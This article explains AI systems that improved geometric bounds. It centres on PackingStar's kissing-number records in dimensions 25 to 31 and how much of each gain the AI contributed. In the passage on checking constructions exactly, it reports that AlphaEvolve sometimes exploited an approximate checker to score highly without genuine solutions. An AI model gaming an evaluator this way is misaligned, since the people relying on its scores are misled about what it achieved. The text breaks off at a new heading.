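# PackingStar compared with other AI systems that improved geometric and combinatorial bounds

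## What it takes to improve a bound

The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Finding it is a problem in discrete geometry, the study of how separate objects such as points, spheres and tiles fit together. The problem can be posed in any number of dimensions, but mathematicians know the exact answer in only six. In the others, they have a lower and an upper bound, and the answer must lie between them. Since 2025, artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved some of these bounds.

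*Finding Kissing Numbers with Game-theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that PackingStar, an AI system from Peking University, Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science, found larger arrangements of spheres in dimensions 25 to 31. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which has a language model write search programs, had already improved the bound in dimension 11. Other AI systems, mathematicians and people running ordinary optimisation software work on related problems about packings, graphs and codes. Comparing them requires some idea of what counts as an improvement and how to verify one.

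### Exact values and bounds

In the plane the spheres are circles, and exactly six fit around a seventh of the same size. In three dimensions the maximum is 12, which took far longer to prove. Isaac Newton and the astronomer David Gregory supposedly discussed the question in 1694, with Newton favouring 12 and Gregory thinking a 13th sphere might fit. As Pfender and Ziegler (2004) explain in *Kissing Numbers, Sphere Packings, and Some Unexpected Proofs*, twelve spheres that touch the central one at the corners of an icosahedron have visible gaps between them, and it is not obvious that the gaps can't be combined to make room for another. Schütte and van der Waerden proved Newton right in 1953.

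The kissing number is 2 in one dimension (one neighbour on each side), 24 in four, 240 in eight and 196,560 in twenty-four. The only other dimensions where the exact value is known are two and three. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still listed the same six dimensions in September 2026.

We can show that the kissing number in the plane is at least 6 by laying six pennies flat around a seventh so that each touches it, without checking any other arrangement. The 6 is a lower bound, and the arrangement is a construction, an explicit object whose existence proves the bound.

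Showing that the number is at most 6 means ruling out every possible arrangement of seven circles. This is easy in the plane. With seven circles around a centre, the seven angles between neighbours add up to 360°, so at least one is no more than 360/7, about 51.4°. Neighbours less than 60° apart overlap, so seven circles can't fit. This makes 6 an upper bound as well as a lower bound, so it is the exact value.

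A similar argument works in any dimension. *On kissing numbers and spherical codes in high dimensions* (2018) describes drawing a cap of angular radius 30° around each contact point. The caps cannot overlap, so their total area cannot exceed the area of the sphere. In three dimensions each cap covers about 6.7% of the sphere, which proves that no arrangement can have more than 14 contact points. The true maximum is 12.

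Cohn and Li (2024), in *Improved kissing numbers in seventeen through twenty-one dimensions*, tabulate the bounds up to dimension 24. A few rows show how uneven the knowledge is:

| Dimension | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 40 | 44 |
| 8 | 240 | 240 |
| 11 | 604 | 868 |
| 17 | 5,730 | 10,978 |
| 24 | 196,560 | 196,560 |

Even in five dimensions, nobody knows whether a 41st sphere can touch the central one. Most of the AI results concern lower bounds, which a single new construction can improve.

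### From spheres to cosines

Give every sphere radius 1 and put the centre of the middle one at the origin. A touching sphere then has its centre at distance 2, at the point 2*x*, where *x* is a unit vector (an arrow of length 1) pointing towards it. Two touching spheres, in directions *x* and *y*, avoid overlapping when their centres are at least 2 apart:

$$|2x-2y|^2 = 8 - 8\langle x,y\rangle \ge 4, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \langle x,y\rangle \le \tfrac12 .$$

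Here ⟨*x*, *y*⟩ is the inner product, which for unit vectors equals the cosine of the angle between them. So "non-overlapping" means that every pairwise cosine is at most 1/2 or, equivalently, that every angle is at least 60°. The problem is now about points on a sphere.

A spherical code is a finite set of points on a unit sphere with a limit on how close any two may be. The generalised kissing number *K*(*n*, α) is the size of the largest such code in *n* dimensions when the limit is α instead of 1/2. Ma and colleagues note that α = 1/3 corresponds to counting the spheres that can touch two mutually touching spheres at once, and α = 1/4 to counting those that can touch three.

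The cosines of all the pairs fit into a table called the Gram matrix, with one row and one column per point. For the six pennies, numbered around the circle, it is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}
1 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & -1 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12\\
\tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & -1 & -\tfrac12\\
-\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & -1\\
-1 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12\\
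-\tfrac12 & -1 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1 & \tfrac12\\
\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & -1 & -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 1
\end{pmatrix}.$$

Neighbouring pennies are 60° apart, so their cosine is 1/2 and they touch. Pennies two steps apart have cosine −1/2, and opposite pennies have −1. No off-diagonal entry exceeds 1/2, so no two pennies overlap. The arrangement's cosine set, the values that occur between different points, is {−1, −1/2, 1/2}.

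To describe a configuration of points in *n* dimensions, a symmetric table needs entries that are consistent with each other as well as small enough. Besides meeting the limit of 1/2, the table must have three properties.

- **Its diagonal entries are all 1**, since each vector has length 1.
- **It is positive semidefinite.** For any choice of weights *w*₁, *w*₂, …, the sum of all the products *wᵢwⱼGᵢⱼ* must be zero or more, because that sum is the squared length of the vector *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ⋯. Suppose someone proposes three points, each exactly opposite the other two. The table has three 1s and six −1s, and with all weights equal to 1 the sum is −3. No vector has a squared length of −3, so no such points exist.
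- **Its rank is at most *n***. The rank is the number of independent rows, and it equals the number of dimensions the points need. A 7 × 7 table with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere passes every other test, but it describes seven mutually perpendicular directions and has rank 7. It does not put a seventh penny in the plane. In the hexagon's table, each row from the third onwards equals the previous row minus the one before that, so two rows generate everything and the rank is 2.

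Conversely, any table that meets these conditions comes from a set of points, unique up to rotation and reflection. A program can therefore search for tables first and find the coordinates later, as PackingStar does.

Gram matrices also help with upper bounds. If *N* points, in any dimension, have pairwise cosines of at most −1/2, the entries of their Gram matrix add up to at most *N* − *N*(*N* − 1)/2. The sum cannot be negative, so *N* is at most 3 for every such arrangement.

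In the early 1970s Philippe Delsarte found a much stronger version, which first applies a polynomial *f* to every entry. For suitable polynomials, the sum of the new entries is at least *c*₀*N*², where *c*₀ is a positive constant computed from *f*. If *f* is also zero or negative between −1 and 1/2, the off-diagonal entries add nothing positive, so the sum is at most *N* *f*(1) and *N* ≤ *f*(1)/*c*₀. Pfender and Ziegler show that in eight dimensions the polynomial (*t* − 1/2)*t*²(*t* + 1/2)²(*t* + 1) gives exactly 240. In four dimensions the best polynomial of this kind gives only 25, and Oleg Musin had to modify the method to reach 24.

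### The Leech lattice

A lattice is a regular grid of points, made by adding and subtracting whole-number multiples of a few basic vectors. The Leech lattice, which John Leech built in 1967 from an error-correcting code, is an exceptionally symmetric one in 24 dimensions. Its shortest vectors give the kissing number there. Pfender and Ziegler write them in whole numbers:

- 97,152 vectors have eight coordinates equal to ±2 and sixteen zeros.
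- 1,104 have two coordinates equal to ±4 and the rest zero.
- 98,304 have one coordinate equal to ±3 and twenty-three equal to ±1.

The 196,560 vectors use only certain sign patterns and positions. Each has squared length 32, and no two different vectors have an inner product above 16, so they satisfy the rule that the cosine between them is at most 1/2. The only cosines that occur between different vectors are −1, ±1/2, ±1/4 and 0.

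Slices of this arrangement gave the records in dimensions 17 to 23 for decades. It also serves as a base for building upwards. To reach 25 dimensions, choose a set *S* of Leech vectors, scaled to length 1, whose pairwise cosines are at most 1/4. Remove each vector *x* in *S* and put two points in its place, one on each side of the 24-dimensional slice:

$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,x,\ \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\left(\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,x,\ -\tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\right).$$

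Two points on the same side have cosine (2/3)⟨*x*, *x*′⟩ + 1/3, which is at most 1/2 exactly when ⟨*x*, *x*′⟩ is at most 1/4. All other pairs that include a raised copy have cosines below 1/2. Each replacement adds one point, for a total of 196,560 + |*S*|, so improving the 25-dimensional bound this way means finding a larger *S*. Similar constructions work in the next few dimensions, where there is more room for the raised copies.

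### Cheap to check, hard to find

Checking a construction takes no insight. A list of 600 points has 179,700 pairs, and a computer can calculate all their inner products almost instantly. The full Leech configuration has about 19 billion pairs, which is still a modest job for one machine. The person checking doesn't need to know how the points were found or trust the program that found them.

The arithmetic needs care because good configurations contain many spheres in exact contact. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits and rounds off the rest. The usual coordinates of the hexagon involve √3, so rounding may put a legal pair slightly above the limit of 1/2, or hide an overlap smaller than the rounding error. Allowing a small tolerance fixes the first problem but worsens the second, especially when an optimiser can exploit the tolerance. *Mathematical exploration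 and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with AlphaEvolve, which sometimes exploited a checker that tested a condition only approximately and returned high scores without genuine solutions.

Whole-number coordinates avoid rounding errors. The hexagon can be written exactly in three coordinates as the six orderings of 1, −1 and 0. These vectors lie in a plane because their coordinates add up to zero. Each has squared length 2, and any two are at squared distance 2 or more. *GigaEvo* (2025), a paper on an open-source program search framework, describes the same test in higher dimensions: all vectors must have the same squared length *r*², and every pair must be at squared distance at least *r*². The program checks every pair with integers of unlimited size, so nothing gets rounded. A Gram matrix of fractions can be checked just as exactly,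 even when the coordinates are irrational, as they are for the hexagon in the plane.

Some configurations have no convenient exact form. Yang and colleagues handle part of their 25-dimensional construction with interval arithmetic, which represents each number by a range certain to contain it. If the whole range for a pair's cosine lies below 1/2, this proves that the pair satisfies the inequality. The method works only when the cosine is strictly below 1/2, so pairs at exactly 1/2 still need an exact argument.

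Improvements are rare partly because there are so many possibilities. The cosines that a new point in 24 dimensions makes with 24 independent points fix its position. Even if each cosine may take only the six Leech values, there are 6²⁴ combinations for that one point, nearly five quintillion. Most of them correspond to no unit vector.

Another reason is that a search can get stuck in a local optimum, an arrangement that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. For the related problem of packing spheres densely throughout space, *Packing, coding, and ground states* (Cohn, 2016) reports 2,408 local maxima of density among lattices in eight dimensions alone. Getting from a good kissing configuration to a better one may mean rearranging thousands of points together.

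People have relied heavily on symmetry because it narrows the search, but the best arrangements may not be symmetric. In Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Discover New Way for Spheres to ‘Kiss’*, the mathematician Gabriele Nebe said there is "no good way to find" structures without symmetry.

### Ways of searching

**Local search** starts from an object and keeps making small changes that improve it. For spheres, a search might start with one more sphere than the current record, let some of them overlap, and nudge them until the overlap disappears. Local search is fast and simple, but it gets stuck in local optima and does not learn from one run to the next.

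**Tree search** treats a construction as a sequence of choices, each opening further branches, and spends more effort on branches that have scored well. One common rule, which Ma and colleagues use in a preliminary stage of PackingStar, picks the branch *b* with the largest value of

$$Q(b) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(b)}},$$

where *Q*(*b*) is the branch's estimated value, *N*(*b*) is how often the search has tried it, *N* is the number of visits to the point where the branches divide, and *c* is a constant. The second term favours branches that the search has neglected, so one lucky early score does not settle everything.

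In **reinforcement learning**, a program builds an object, receives a score called the reward, and adjusts itself so that choices leading to high scores become more likely. The method needs no examples of correct answers, so it can be used on problems where none are known. PackingStar's reward is the number of rows in the finished Gram matrix, which equals the number of spheres.

**Program search** looks for code that builds or finds an object, instead of searching for the object directly. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, writes and revises the programs, and the best-scoring ones become the starting material for the next round. An evaluator, which is code that people usually write, runs each program and scores what it produces. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that this approach might help because many good mathematical objects can be described by short programs,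 while the far more numerous mediocre ones often cannot. A program that itself carries out a search can also try millions of candidates for each call to the language model.

These methods combine freely. PackingStar uses tree search inside reinforcement learning, and a language model can perfectly well write a local search.

### Telling one record from another

In a table of records every improvement looks alike: an old number and a new one. Three questions bring out the differences.

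A system can search over coordinates, cosines, subsets of a known lattice, or programs. This choice determines which objects it can find. For example, a search over subsets of the Leech lattice vectors cannot find a point outside them.

Improvements to bounds differ in kind and size. A construction raises one lower bound in one dimension, a formula may cover infinitely many cases, and an upper bound rules out even arrangements that nobody has tried. A record can come from adding one sphere to an old configuration or from finding a new way to build configurations.

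People chose the problem and usually wrote the evaluator. They may also have provided the starting configuration, the list of allowed cosines, or the theorem that turns a modest subset into a record several dimensions higher. If the Leech lattice provides 196,560 of the points, the AI system's contribution is the remaining few hundred or few thousand and how it found them.

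## What PackingStar found and how much was new

PackingStar's best-known results are lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 25 to 31, where the previous records dated from 2016. Ma and colleagues report these figures:

| Dimension | Previous record | PackingStar | Extra spheres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 197,048 | 197,056 | 8 |
| 26 | 198,512 | 198,550 | 38 |
| 27 | 199,976 | 200,044 | 68 |
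| 28 | 204,368 | 204,520 | 152 |
| 29 | 208,272 | 209,496 | 1,224 |
| 30 | 219,984 | 220,440 | 456 |
| 31 | 232,874 | 238,350 | 5,476 |

The 31-dimensional figure comes from the June 2026 version of the PackingStar paper. The first version, from November 2025, gave 238,078, with a note that more computing time should raise it to 238,350.

All seven configurations follow the same method, which mathematicians published in 2011. It starts from the 196,560 shortest vectors of the Leech lattice. How much PackingStar added depends on which parts of the method it changed.

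### The Leech lifting recipe

Before 2011 the record in 25 dimensions was 196,656, only 96 more than the exact value in 24 dimensions. Nobody had improved the records in this range since 1982. Cohn, Jiao, Kumar and Torquato thought the numbers grew too slowly from one dimension to the next to be optimal. In *Rigidity of spherical codes* (2011) they beat the 25-dimensional record while keeping the whole Leech arrangement as a slice. Then they dropped that requirement and improved the records in all seven dimensions.

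Their idea in 25 dimensions is the one described earlier: choose Leech vectors whose pairwise cosines are at most 1/4, and replace each with two copies, one raised and one lowered. With *d* extra dimensions there are more directions to move in than up and down. So take a kissing configuration in those *d* dimensions, treat its points as directions, and divide them into groups *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ. Give each group its own set *S*ᵢ of Leech vectors, with no vector in two sets. Then replace every *x* in *S*ᵢ with one point for each direction *t* in *T*ᵢ:

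$$\left(\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,x,\ \sqrt{\tfrac13}\,t\right).$$

The cosine between two of these points is (2/3)⟨*x*, *x*′⟩ + (1/3)⟨*t*, *t*′⟩. It must be at most 1/2, and there are only a few cases to check.

- **Same Leech vector, different directions.** The first term is 2/3, so ⟨*t*, *t*′⟩ has to be −1/2 or less. Directions in the same group must therefore be at least 120° apart.
- **Different vectors from the same set.** Their cosine is at most 1/4, so even with the same direction the total is at most 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2.
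- **Vectors from different sets.** Both cosines are at most 1/2, which gives at most 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2.
- **A lifted point and a Leech vector left in place.** The cosine is at most √(2/3) × 1/2, about 0.41.

Each vector in *S*ᵢ makes way for |*T*ᵢ| points, a net gain of |*T*ᵢ| − 1. The configuration therefore has

$$196{,}560+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\bigl(|T_i|-1\bigr)\,|S_i|$$

points.

A few more points may fit using only the new dimensions, with zeros in all 24 Leech coordinates. Such a point, in direction *u*, is perpendicular to every Leech vector left in place. Its cosine with a point lifted in direction *t* is ⟨*u*, *t*⟩/√3, which is at most 1/2 if *u* is at least 30° from every *t*. In 26 dimensions the directions *t* form a hexagon, and rotating it by 30° gives six more points.

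If all the sets *S*ᵢ have the same size *s*, and *N* directions fall into *m* groups, the sum is *s* times a multiplier, *N* − *m*. No group can have more than three directions, because at most three points can have pairwise cosines of −1/2 or less. For a given *N*, the multiplier is therefore largest when all the directions can be divided into equilateral triangles.

The same recipe can produce a bigger configuration in three ways: with larger sets of Leech vectors, fewer groups, or extra points. PackingStar's records use all three.

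### Where the extra spheres came from

Kallal, Kan and Wang set the previous records in *Improved Lower Bounds for Kissing Numbers in Dimensions 25 Through 31* (2016). They used the same method but searched by computer for larger sets, reaching 488 vectors. They said their constructions were not optimal. PackingStar found sets of 496. In 25 dimensions, where the multiplier is 1, this raises the lower bound by eight.

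Dimension 28 adds four dimensions to the Leech lattice's 24. The best kissing configuration in four dimensions has 24 points, which split into eight triangles, so the multiplier is 24 − 8 = 16. Kallal, Kan and Wang already had this split. PackingStar's larger sets add 16 × 8 = 128 spheres and the extra points add another 24, for a gain of 152.

Dimension 31 is different. The auxiliary configuration has 126 points in seven dimensions. Kallal, Kan and Wang divided them into 24 triangles and 27 pairs, for a multiplier of 126 − 51 = 75. PackingStar's construction divides them into 42 triangles with nothing left over, which raises the multiplier to 84:

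$$196{,}560 + 84\times 496 + 126 = 238{,}350.$$

Putting 488 back into this formula gives 237,678. The larger sets therefore account for only 672 of the 5,476 extra spheres. Another 126 are the extra points, and the remaining 4,678 come from the better division into groups. (That last figure includes a small correction. Some of the 2016 sets must have had fewer than 488 vectors, since their total is 286 below what the old formula gives with full-sized sets.)

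The same calculation for every dimension gives:

| Dimension | Larger sets | Better grouping | Extra points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 26 | 32 | 0 | 6 | 38 |
| 27 | 56 | 0 | 12 | 68 |
| 28 | 128 | 0 | 24 | 152 |
| 29 | 208 | 976 | 40 | 1,224 |
| 30 | 384 | 0 | 72 | 456 |
| 31 | 672 | 4,678 | 126 | 5,476 |

About three quarters of all the added spheres come from regrouping 40 points in five dimensions and 126 in seven.

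The sets must also be disjoint, which limited the first version of the 31-dimensional result. The construction needs 42 sets of 496 vectors, with no vector in more than one set. The first version's total of 238,078 implies that the sets then available were 136 vectors short in total. Each missing vector reduces the count by two spheres, which explains the gap of 272.

For the 126 directions in seven dimensions, 42 groups is the fewest possible, since no group can have more than three. The 40 directions in dimension 29 need at least 14 groups, and PackingStar reaches that minimum with twelve triangles and two pairs. Ma and colleagues went further in the first version of their paper, writing that the evidence "strongly suggests" their template is optimal within this recipe.

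That can't be right in dimension 27. PackingStar's construction there keeps the old division of twelve directions into two triangles and three pairs, with a multiplier of 7. But the twelve orderings of 1, −1, 0 and 0 also form a three-dimensional kissing configuration (their coordinates add up to zero), and they split into four triangles:

| Triangle | Directions |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1, 0, 0), (0, 1, −1, 0), (−1, 0, 1, 0) |
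| 2 | (1, 0, −1, 0), (0, 0, 1, −1), (−1, 0, 0, 1) |
| 3 | (1, 0, 0, −1), (0, −1, 0, 1), (−1, 1, 0, 0) |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0, −1), (0, 0, −1, 1), (0, −1, 1, 0) |

The vectors in a row have squared length 2, and any two of them have inner product −1, so the cosine between them is −1/2. The multiplier becomes 8, and the formula gives 196,560 + 8 × 496 = 200,528 before any extra points. That is 484 more than PackingStar's figure. This requires four disjoint sets, which are available because the construction in dimension 28 uses eight.

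### What the search was given, and what people made of the results

The conclusion of the first version describes PackingStar as trained "without any human-designed priors". This is hard to reconcile with the setup for dimensions 25 to 31. To find the sets *S*ᵢ, the researchers restricted the system to Leech vectors and the cosines −1, 0 and ±1/4. The system then searched 196,560 known candidates for a large compatible set by means of a two-player game, in which one player fills in the table of cosines and the other corrects poor entries. That search is still difficult, and the set found in 2016 had only 488 vectors. But people supplied the Leech lattice, the limit of 1/4 and the theorem that turns a set into a record.

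The 31-dimensional result, by far the largest gain, also came partly from a person's ideas. The list of author contributions credits Z.M. (Zihao Mao) with practical insights about lattices and codes, particularly for this construction, and the first version called them "core insights". The list doesn't separate what Mao suggested from what the search found, so the 42 triangles should not be credited wholly to either.

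The triangles are not an obvious find. The 126 points form 63 opposite pairs, or axes, and a regular hexagon uses three axes and contains two triangles. Ma and colleagues prove that the points cannot be divided into 21 hexagons, which rules out the natural approach of splitting each hexagon into its two triangles. They mark 28 of the axes so that every hexagon contains an odd number of marked ones. Twenty-one hexagons would therefore contain an odd number of marked axes in total, but 28 is even. At most 20 hexagons fit, with three perpendicular axes left over. PackingStar's solution never uses a triangle together with its opposite, and its discoverers cannot yet explain conceptually why it exists.

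The 496-vector set is better understood. Kallal, Kan and Wang's sets of 488 had no apparent geometric structure, but this one divides into 28 blocks of 16 points and one block of 48. Each block of 16 is a cross-polytope, which here consists of the points at distance 1 from the center in both directions along eight perpendicular axes. The other 48 points are related to a "cross" of 24 perpendicular axes that John Conway and Robert Curtis used to study the Leech lattice's symmetries. In suitable coordinates, changing the signs of certain coordinates gives 64 symmetries of the 496-point set. Only eight of them preserve the full set of Leech vectors, so someone building such sets from the lattice's own symmetries could easily miss this one.

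This regularity led Ma and colleagues to conjecture that 496 is the maximum and that the resulting 25-dimensional configuration might attain the kissing number. Within a year, *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 25–31* (2026) ruled out the second possibility by starting from PackingStar's configurations and raising the lower bound to 197,058. Even a proof that 496 is the largest possible set would not have established the kissing number, because the best arrangement in 25 dimensions need not follow this construction.

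### Has anyone else checked?

Ma and colleagues describe their records as independently validated. Readers can check the lower bounds in dimensions 25 to 31 themselves, because the lifting argument is short enough to verify by hand and the rest involves only finite lists. The project's online repository contains the configurations and the verification code. In the usual whole-number coordinates, every Leech vector has squared length 32, so a cosine of at most 1/4 means an inner product of at most 8. The code checks this exactly for six different sets of 496 vectors. The September 2026 paper used the configurations, which is good evidence that people outside the project can work with them.

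Checking the arithmetic does not show whether a result is important. AcademicJobs' *Kissing Number Breakthrough*, a news item on a jobs site, dates the public announcement to 14 February 2026 and says that the team "shattered longstanding barriers". Published assessments by mathematicians outside the project are hard to find. In the paper's acknowledgements, the PackingStar team thanks Henry Cohn, a leading specialist on these problems who co-invented the lifting recipe, for comments and suggestions on generalised kissing configurations. His comments show expert interest but are not an independent review.

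### Thirteen dimensions is not an overall record

AcademicJobs also lists a "significant advancement" in dimension 13 beside the seven new lower bounds, which makes it easy to read as an eighth. It isn't one. PackingStar found 1,146 spheres, while the best known arrangement has 1,154, as the table of known values in Ma and colleagues' own supplement shows. (Another passage of the supplement has 1,152, but this makes no difference to the comparison.)

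PackingStar beat the record for rational configurations, in which every pairwise cosine is a fraction. The previous best, with 1,130 spheres, dates from 1971. In 1999 Zinoviev and Ericson reached 1,154 by moving some of those spheres, which made some of the cosines irrational. The new rational configuration is easy to check exactly and might be a starting point for something larger, as the 1971 one was, but so far it has not led to a new bound.

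The structure is interesting, though, and here people took over from the search. Ma and colleagues removed 138 points and found that the remaining 1,008 combine two well-known configurations: 72 points in six dimensions and 126 in seven. They worked out a general construction, which they call a fibre tensor product. Split each configuration into nine groups whose members are at least 90° apart, so that the first has groups of 8 and the second has groups of 14. Combine each point *x* in one group with each point *x*′ in the matching group, as

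$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}(x,x').$$

The cosine between two combined points is the average of the two original cosines. If both parts differ, each cosine is at most 1/2, and so is the average. If only one part differs, its cosine is at most 0 and the unchanged part's cosine is 1, so the average is again at most 1/2. This gives 9 × 8 × 14 = 1,008 points. Another 54 points that use only the first six dimensions and 84 that use only the last seven also fit, for a total of 1,146.

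With other ingredients, the same construction gives 72, 240, 840, 1,932 and 4,320 points in dimensions 6, 8, 12, 14 and 16. These match the known bounds in the supplement's table. The construction gives one explanation for several old results, which a list of 1,146 points could not do by itself.

### Records for other angles

The later version of the paper gives much more space to generalised kissing numbers. PackingStar's records for a maximum cosine of 1/4 include 81 points in 12 dimensions, 405 in 20 and 567 in 21. Its records for a maximum cosine of 1/3 include 252 points in 14 dimensions and 578 in 17.

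Each 578-point code consists of the north and south poles and two copies of a known 16-dimensional code of 288 points whose pairwise cosines are at most 1/4. One copy lies 1/3 above the 16-dimensional slice and the other 1/3 below it, both scaled by √(8/9) to keep the points on the unit sphere. Two points on the same level have cosine at most (8/9)(1/4) + 1/9 = 1/3. Points on opposite levels have cosine (8/9)⟨*a*, *b*⟩ − 1/9, which is at most 1/3 if the two copies together form an ordinary kissing configuration. PackingStar found four essentially different ways of fitting them together.

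For some of these codes Ma and colleagues also prove optimality, a stronger kind of result than anything they have for dimensions 25 to 31. But the theorems apply only when the cosines come from a fixed list. The codes with 81, 405 and 567 points use just three cosines: −1/2, −1/8 and 1/4. Delsarte's method then works with the polynomial

$$p(t)=\left(t-\tfrac14\right)\left(t+\tfrac18\right)\left(t+\tfrac12\right).$$

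It is zero at all three allowed cosines, so the off-diagonal entries add nothing to the sum, and the bound is *p*(1)/*c*₀ as before. Here *p*(1) = 81/64 and, in *n* dimensions with *n* below 24, *c*₀ = (24 − *n*)/(64*n*), which gives

$$N\le\frac{81n}{24-n},$$

which is exactly 81 for *n* = 12, 405 for *n* = 20 and 567 for *n* = 21.

The argument fails if other cosines are allowed. The polynomial is positive between −1/2 and −1/8, so a pair with cosine −1/4, for example, would add to the sum and weaken the bound. Ma and colleagues mark the 81-point code as not optimal among all codes with the same maximum cosine. It is the best possible with three particular cosines, but that does not make 81 the generalised kissing number. The codes of 405 and 567 points have no such mark, but the theorem does not settle whether they are optimal when other cosines are allowed.

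A fourth theorem covers 352 points in 22 dimensions with cosines −1 and ±1/5. Its proof uses a stronger method that places conditions on triples of points as well as pairs. Like the earlier theorems, it applies only to configurations with the listed cosines.

### What "new structures" means

The first version of the paper reports over 6,000 new structures in 14 and other dimensions. The 14-dimensional structures only match the known bound of 1,932. They count as different because no rotation, reflection or relabelling turns one into another.

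The four 578-point codes have the same collection of cosine lists, where each list gives the cosines from one point to all the others, but their symmetries differ. In the most symmetric code, 576 of the points are equivalent to one another, while in the others these points fall into three classes. PackingStar also found at least 31 versions of the 81-point code with the same cosine counts. Some of them have little symmetry, although a mathematician might previously have expected a code that meets an exact bound to be unique or at least highly symmetric. Finding such versions seems more informative than a count in the thousands.

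Other finds are only partly new. The 352-point code was already in the literature as an equiangular tight frame, a very regular system of lines. According to Ma and colleagues, nobody had noticed that it sets a record for cosine 1/5. The most symmetric versions of the 81-, 405- and 567-point codes lie inside a famous code of 891 points in 22 dimensions, whose maximum cosine is also 1/4. Anyone studying slices of that code could have found them.

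(The 891-point code does not help with the records in dimensions 25 to 31, although it is much larger than 496 and meets the same limit. It contains pairs with cosine −1/8, which never occurs between Leech vectors, so it can't be a subset of them.)

Once they had noticed the connection, Ma and colleagues searched slices of known codes directly. They used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates, on the 891-point code and on parts of the Leech configuration. Filling the gaps in some of the slices produced 25 further lower bounds. They compared most of these with Cohn's (2024) *Table of spherical codes*, which lists the best codes he knew of with up to 1,024 points in up to 32 dimensions. Some gains are large, such as from 869 to 1,155 points in 18 dimensions at cosine 3/8, and others are tiny, such as from 769 to 771 in 16 dimensions at 2/5. Although these bounds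 appear in the same paper, they came from a separate method that people devised after studying PackingStar's output, so they are not evidence for the two-player game.

Similarly, the supplement credits Cohn with a construction of the 252-point code in 14 dimensions that uses seven of the nine groups of 14 points from the 126-point configuration. A computer enumeration then showed that his construction produces exactly three different codes. PackingStar also found versions of the code that this construction does not produce.

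The most symmetric of the four 578-point codes comes from two disjoint 288-point codes inside the Barnes–Wall configuration, the standard arrangement of 4,320 points in 16 dimensions. This raised the question of whether the whole configuration can be divided into fifteen such 288-point codes, since 4,320 is 15 × 288. An exhaustive search, which used symmetry to reduce the number of cases, proved that it cannot, because at most twelve can be disjoint.

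### A code in 78 dimensions that people derived

The most elaborate result of this analysis is a code of 142,155 points in 78 dimensions. Ma and colleagues, rather than PackingStar, found it by predicting its size from a pattern in the smaller codes and then building it with group theory.

The pattern begins with the 891-point code, which contains 693 copies of a 27-point code from six dimensions. The number 693 also occurs in a network of 3,510 nodes, where each node is joined to 693 others. The group Fi₂₂ acts as the symmetries of this network. It is one of the 26 sporadic simple groups, which are finite groups that cannot be broken down into smaller ones and do not belong to any infinite family.

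Suppose, then, that a larger code contains 3,510 blocks of 891 points, one for each node. Let two blocks share a 27-point code when their nodes are joined, and no points otherwise. Each block has 693 such overlaps, which should be its 693 copies of the 27-point code. Every point of the block then lies in 693 × 27 / 891 = 21 of the overlaps, and therefore in 22 blocks altogether. Counting all the pairs of a point and a block that contains it in two ways gives

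$$22N = 3{,}510\times 891,\qquad N=142{,}155.$$

Fi₂₂ has a standard action on 142,155 objects, and a 78-dimensional representation of the group maps them to points on a sphere. The cosines of the angles between distinct points are −1/2, −5/16, −1/8, 1/16 and 1/4, so the maximum is 1/4, as hoped.

Humans discovered this code, prompted by machine output, and it isn't optimal. Ma and colleagues found gaps where more points fit without any cosine exceeding 1/4, so the generalised kissing number in 78 dimensions is larger than 142,155. They proved that the code is optimal among those whose cosines all come from the five listed values and in which every point has at least 154 others at cosine −1/2. The second condition is very restrictive. In the general version, a code in *d* + 1 dimensions has maximum cosine 1/4, and each point has at least 2*d* others at −1/2. For *d* up to 45, such codes can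 exist only in 2, 6 and 22 dimensions, where the examples are a triangle, the 27-point code and the 891-point code. These three belong to an infinite family whose next member has 114,939 points in 86 dimensions. The Fi₂₂ code is the only known example outside that family, and whether there are others is an open problem.

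## AlphaTensor and FunSearch: earlier examples of the two methods

Years before PackingStar, Wagner's *Constructions in combinatorics via neural networks* (2021) used reinforcement learning to look for graphs that disprove conjectures. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with edges joining some of the pairs. Wagner's program goes through the possible edges one at a time, and a small neural network gives the probability of including each. A scoring function then grades the finished graph. The program keeps the best graphs in each batch, adjusts the network to make the choices behind them more likely, and repeats the process. Only the scoring function changes from one conjecture to the next. One conjecture stated that two standard quantities of a connected graph with *n* vertices always add up to at least √(*n* − 1) + 1. After a few hours on an ordinary PC, the program found a 19-vertex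 graph with a sum of about 5.16, below the conjectured minimum of 5.24. Wagner learned afterwards that Stevanović had already disproved the conjecture with a 600-vertex graph.

The program did not find a counterexample to another conjecture. A counterexample needed a negative score, and after a few days the program's best 30-vertex graph still scored about 0.4. But the best graphs all had the same shape, a long path with a star near its middle, so Wagner enlarged that shape by hand and found a counterexample with 203 vertices. *Reinforcement learning for graph theory, I. Reimplementation of Wagner's approach* (2024) describes a similar case, a later conjecture for which the search found no counterexample but suggested what one should look like.

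Google DeepMind's AlphaTensor and FunSearch worked on better-known problems. AlphaTensor uses reinforcement learning, as PackingStar does, while FunSearch searches for programs and preceded AlphaEvolve. Other methods have since matched or beaten most of their results, often with much less computation.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer products

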